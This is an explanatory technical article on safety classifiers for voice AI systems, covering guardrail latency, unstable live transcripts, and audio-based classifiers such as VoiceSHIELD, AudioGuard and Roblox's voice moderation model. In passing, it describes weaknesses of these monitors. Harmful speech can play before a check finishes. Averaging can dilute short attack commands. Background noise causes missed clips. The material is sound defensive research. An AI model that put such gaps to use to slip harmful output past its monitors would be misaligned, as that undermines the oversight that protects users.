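A direct-audio system leaves a safety classifier less time to check the output because the system doesn't finish a text before it starts speaking. The time available depends on how far generation runs ahead of playback.

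According to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, the company's toolkit for turn-based voice agents runs guardrails on the transcript of the answer as it arrives. By default, they run after every 100 characters and again on the final transcript. OpenAI says they can often stop unsafe speech before the user hears it, because the model usually produces the transcript faster than the audio plays.

A hundred characters is about 17 words, or nearly 7 seconds of speech. If the transcript arrives five times as fast as the audio plays, the first check can start after 1.3 seconds. If it arrives only as fast as the audio, a harmful opening plays for nearly 7 seconds before the check begins. Developers can shorten the interval, but the first check is then based on fewer words.

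Full-duplex models probably leave the least time for safety checks. They have to adjust to a user who may interrupt at any time, so generating speech far in advance would be of little use. OpenAI made GPT-Live available to outside developers in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* describes two ways to check GPT-Live's speech.

In the setup OpenAI recommends for most applications, the developer's server collects transcript fragments and checks them while the conversation continues. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* suggests a small model with low reasoning effort for light checks. If a check finds a problem, the server can instruct the model to stop speaking and refuse. That instruction can interrupt the model, but it can't undo what the caller has already heard. To ensure silence, the application itself has to mute the output and clear any queued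 audio.

The alternative is to check speech before playing it:

1. The application buffers the model's audio and uses pauses to divide it into segments.
2. It waits for the transcript of a segment and checks it.
3. It plays the segment if the check passes. If the check fails or times out, or the transcript is missing, it discards the segment and uses a safe fallback.

OpenAI warns that buffering adds delay. If the audio arrives at speaking speed, holding back a 6-second segment makes the user wait more than 6 seconds, compared with about 0.4 seconds for the same sentence in a chained system. One-second segments would shorten the wait but contain only two or three words. Discarded speech also stays in the model's context, so the model may continue as though the user had heard it.

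Actions are easier to hold back than words. OpenAI advises developers to run any action that needs approval only after its checks pass, and to block it if a check fails or times out. For an agent that can transfer money, checking transfers this way may prevent more harm than checking its speech, and a short delay before the transfer wouldn't interrupt the conversation.

### Transcripts that change or arrive late

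In written chat, text doesn't change after a streaming classifier has read it, but a live transcript may. Uberti and Malkani explain that in ChatGPT's voice product, the newest message is provisional, and its wording, timing and speaker can change as more speech arrives. The server finalises a message only once one speaker has clearly held the floor. Parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still work on separate turns, so the server has to reconstruct turns from speech that may overlap.

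Text methods are harder to reuse when the transcriber can revise earlier words. A cached result is valid only if the earlier text hasn't changed, and two unsafe verdicts in a row may both depend on a word that the transcriber later corrects. Waiting for the final transcript avoids both problems but delays the check. According to OpenAI, fragments in the GPT-Live interface also arrive unevenly, with approximate timings and no signal that a turn has ended.

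In the turn-based system, the model may start its answer before the transcript of the user's latest words is ready, so a prompt check on the transcript can come too late. OpenAI lets developers turn off automatic responses, check the transcript and then request an answer. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a gateway that blocks prompts before the voice model can answer them. Either way, the user has to wait for both the transcription and the check. This approach doesn't apply to GPT-Live, which controls when it speaks.

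The transcript may also differ from what the model understood, because a direct-audio model works from the sound. A classifier that reads the transcript may then judge different words from the ones the model responded to. OpenAI calls input transcripts a rough guide to what the user said. In a forum post titled *Gemini Live API*, a developer reported saying "My wifi doesn't work" to Google's voice model. The transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the model responded to the wifi problem.

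OpenAI also runs its own checks on what users and the model say in these products as the conversation unfolds, according to its *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). The system can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text, or end the call. The card reports tests of how safely the models respond to difficult prompts, but gives no accuracy or delay for the checks. OpenAI also says that classifiers can halt conversations with the turn-based models, but again gives no figures.

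### Judging the words or the sound

A transcript omits the speaker's tone and apparent age, as well as sounds such as screams and gunshots. It can't show that a voice belongs to a child, or that someone has cloned a politician's voice. These risks can also arise in the system's spoken answers. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* lists unauthorised voice generation among the risks of an earlier direct-audio model, and a transcript can't reveal this misuse when the words themselves are harmless.

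Transcription also introduces errors. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites word error rates of 8% to 12% on noisy speech. At 10%, about 79% of 15-word sentences would contain at least one wrong word if errors were independent. Most mistakes wouldn't change a safety verdict, but turning "transfer 1000" into "transfer 100" could matter a great deal. A chained system avoids this problem for its answers, because the classifier can read the exact text that the synthesiser will voice.

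VoiceSHIELD-Small classifies what users say to a voice assistant directly from the sound. It uses the encoder of Whisper-small, an OpenAI transcription model, which turns a recording into a sequence of activation lists e<sub>t</sub>. VoiceSHIELD averages them,

h = (1/T) · Σ<sub>t=1…T</sub> e<sub>t</sub>,

and passes h to a small classifier. Whisper's decoder can write the transcript at the same time.

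Ranjan and colleagues put the delay of the usual method at 180 to 220 milliseconds for transcription and 50 to 100 for a text check. These add up to 230 to 320 milliseconds, although the paper gives the total as 250 to 320. The table shows VoiceSHIELD's own times in milliseconds:

| Hardware | Classification | With transcript |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 graphics card | 45–60 | 180–220 |
| RTX A4000, a mid-range card | 90–120 | 280–350 |
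| Apple M2 Pro processor | 250–300 | 600–700 |

A chained system has to transcribe the user's speech anyway, so replacing the text check with VoiceSHIELD would save only the 50 to 100 milliseconds that the text check takes. VoiceSHIELD would save more time in a direct-audio system, which doesn't need a transcript before it can answer.

VoiceSHIELD caught 293 of 300 malicious clips in testing and wrongly flagged one of 647 safe ones, but the test was small and easy. The full dataset has 6,310 English clips that voice actors recorded in studios, with safe requests such as "Set a timer for 10 minutes". With one false alarm in 647 clips, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.9%. Four of the seven missed clips had significant background noise, which is common on real calls.

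Averaging may also hide short attacks, as it did for probes on long prompts. VoiceSHIELD pads or trims each clip to 30 seconds. If the padding is included, as the formula suggests, a two-second command accounts for only 7% of the average. Two of the missed clips were shorter than two seconds.

Ranjan and colleagues report no results for a transcript classifier on the same clips, so their experiment doesn't show that sound improves accuracy. Many of the malicious clips, such as requests to reveal the system's instructions, are recognisable from the words alone.

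### Combining both

*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) combines audio and transcript classification. SoundGuard checks the recording for cues such as a child's voice, an explosion, or the voice of any of more than 6,000 public figures. ContentGuard transcribes the speech with Whisper-Large-v3 and classifies the transcript with TextGuard, a small language model. SoundGuard and ContentGuard can run in parallel.

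Rules then combine their scores. A rule might block a recording if the score for a child's voice and the score for sexual content are both at least 0.5. Scores of 0.9 and 0.7 would trigger it, but 0.9 and 0.1 would not, so a recording of a child talking about homework would get through. An operator can change the rules without retraining either part.

The researchers also built a benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, with 13,535 English recordings and translations of some of them into 16 other languages. Much of the speech is synthetic. They tested AudioGuard on its three sets and on four outside sets, and counted a verdict as correct only if it was right about both the sound and the words:

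| System | Average accuracy | Time per recording | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 87.1% | 1.42 s | Local A6000 graphics card |
| Gemini 3 | 74.0% | 3.25 s | Over a network |
| GPT-Audio | 67.2% | 2.54 s | Over a network |
| Gemma 3 | 52.4% | 0.82 s | Not stated |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 49.9% | 1.04 s | Not stated |

The times for Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio include network delay, but AudioGuard's time doesn't, so the table can't show whether AudioGuard computes faster than they do. Gemma 3 and Audio Flamingo 3 were faster than AudioGuard but much less accurate.

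AudioGuard's biggest lead came from recognising voices. On the benchmark's speech recordings, where systems had to name celebrities from their voices, it scored 83.2% and Gemini 3 scored 35.7%. When the researchers scored only the verdict on the words, the results were 93.6% and 93.4%. Some general-purpose models may avoid naming speakers, since OpenAI treats speaker identification as a risk. For a product concerned only with harmful words, AudioGuard's advantage on such recordings would be small.

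The separate scores are also not fully consistent. On one set of recordings, AudioGuard's combined accuracy was 89.0%, higher than the 79.0% reported for sound alone. If a correct verdict requires both parts to be right, the combined accuracy should not be higher than the accuracy for either part.

Kang and colleagues converted training texts into speech and back into text so that TextGuard's training data would include transcription errors. This raised its accuracy on the words from 91.7% to 94.8%, removing more than a third of its errors. Other developers may therefore need to train their text guards in a similar way before using them on transcripts. Mixing background sounds into the speech recordings still lowered AudioGuard's combined accuracy from 83.2% to 79.3%.

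AudioGuard takes 1.4 seconds per recording, which is too slow to check a prompt before a conversational reply. It could still check later sentences of a chained system's answer, after synthesis but before playback, because each sentence takes about 6 seconds to say.

### Human speech at scale

The gaming platform Roblox uses a small audio classifier on voice chat between players. The current version has 320 million parameters, and the company's system handles 10,000 requests a second at peak, according to Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026).

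Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) explains that transcribing every conversation would be too slow and expensive, so the company used transcription to create training data. An automatic pipeline transcribed recordings and labelled them with a text filter, and a compact model learned to predict those labels from the sound. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) acknowledges that transcript labels can't capture everything in voice chat, so the company also trained the model on labels from people. The 2026 version used 250,000 hours of machine-labelled speech and 29,000 hours labelled by people.

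Roblox designed its voice moderation model for segments of up to 15 seconds, because 75% of utterances were shorter than that. In 2024, a distilled version with 48 million parameters took 50 milliseconds to process each second of audio, half as long as a 96-million-parameter model of similar accuracy, so a full segment took about 0.75 seconds. If the system waits for the segment to end, abuse in its first second goes undetected for almost 15 seconds. That delay is acceptable for warning a player afterwards, but much too long for stopping an assistant's answer.

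Roblox's current model catches 61% of abusive speech at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged across languages and weighted by how much players use each one. Roblox reports recall of 67.9% for English, 75.2% for Polish and 29.5% for Czech. A company that tested only in English would badly overestimate the protection Czech speakers get.

In the English test, 68.5% of flags were correct, which implies that about 3% of the phrases were abusive. If only 0.3% of live speech were abusive, about 17% of flags would be correct. The risk of wrong flags is one reason to start with a warning, as Roblox does. Roblox reports that abuse reports in the United States fell by more than 50% per hour of speech after it launched the first version and its notifications, though other changes may have contributed.

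### Which text results have been tested on speech?

| Result from text | Evidence from speech |
|---|---|
| A text guard can judge a complete passage | AudioGuard's tests on transcripts, mostly of synthetic speech |
| A small classifier can be accurate enough to use | Roblox's production system, on human speech |
| A streaming classifier can judge an unfinished answer | None: SentGuard, StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream's results come from written text |
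| A probe can detect harm in the generating model's activations | None: PGuard, SingProbe and Anthropic's results come from models that write text |
| A check can keep ahead of the answer | OpenAI says it often does, but gives no measurements |

The streaming results should carry over best to chained systems, where the classifier still reads text from a language model. Kavumba and colleagues describe StreamGuard as a text-based guardrail, and newer work such as *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) is also limited to text. Direct-audio systems are a bigger change because, for example, their transcripts can lose the punctuation that SentGuard relies on to decide when to run.

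A developer could test this fairly easily by having a synthesiser read out the 813 answers from Qwen's timing test, transcribing them live and running a streaming guard on the transcript. The most useful measure would be how many seconds of harmful speech the user hears before the product stops it. Synthetic voices are clearer than many real ones, so the developer would also need recordings of real conversations, with interruptions and background noise.
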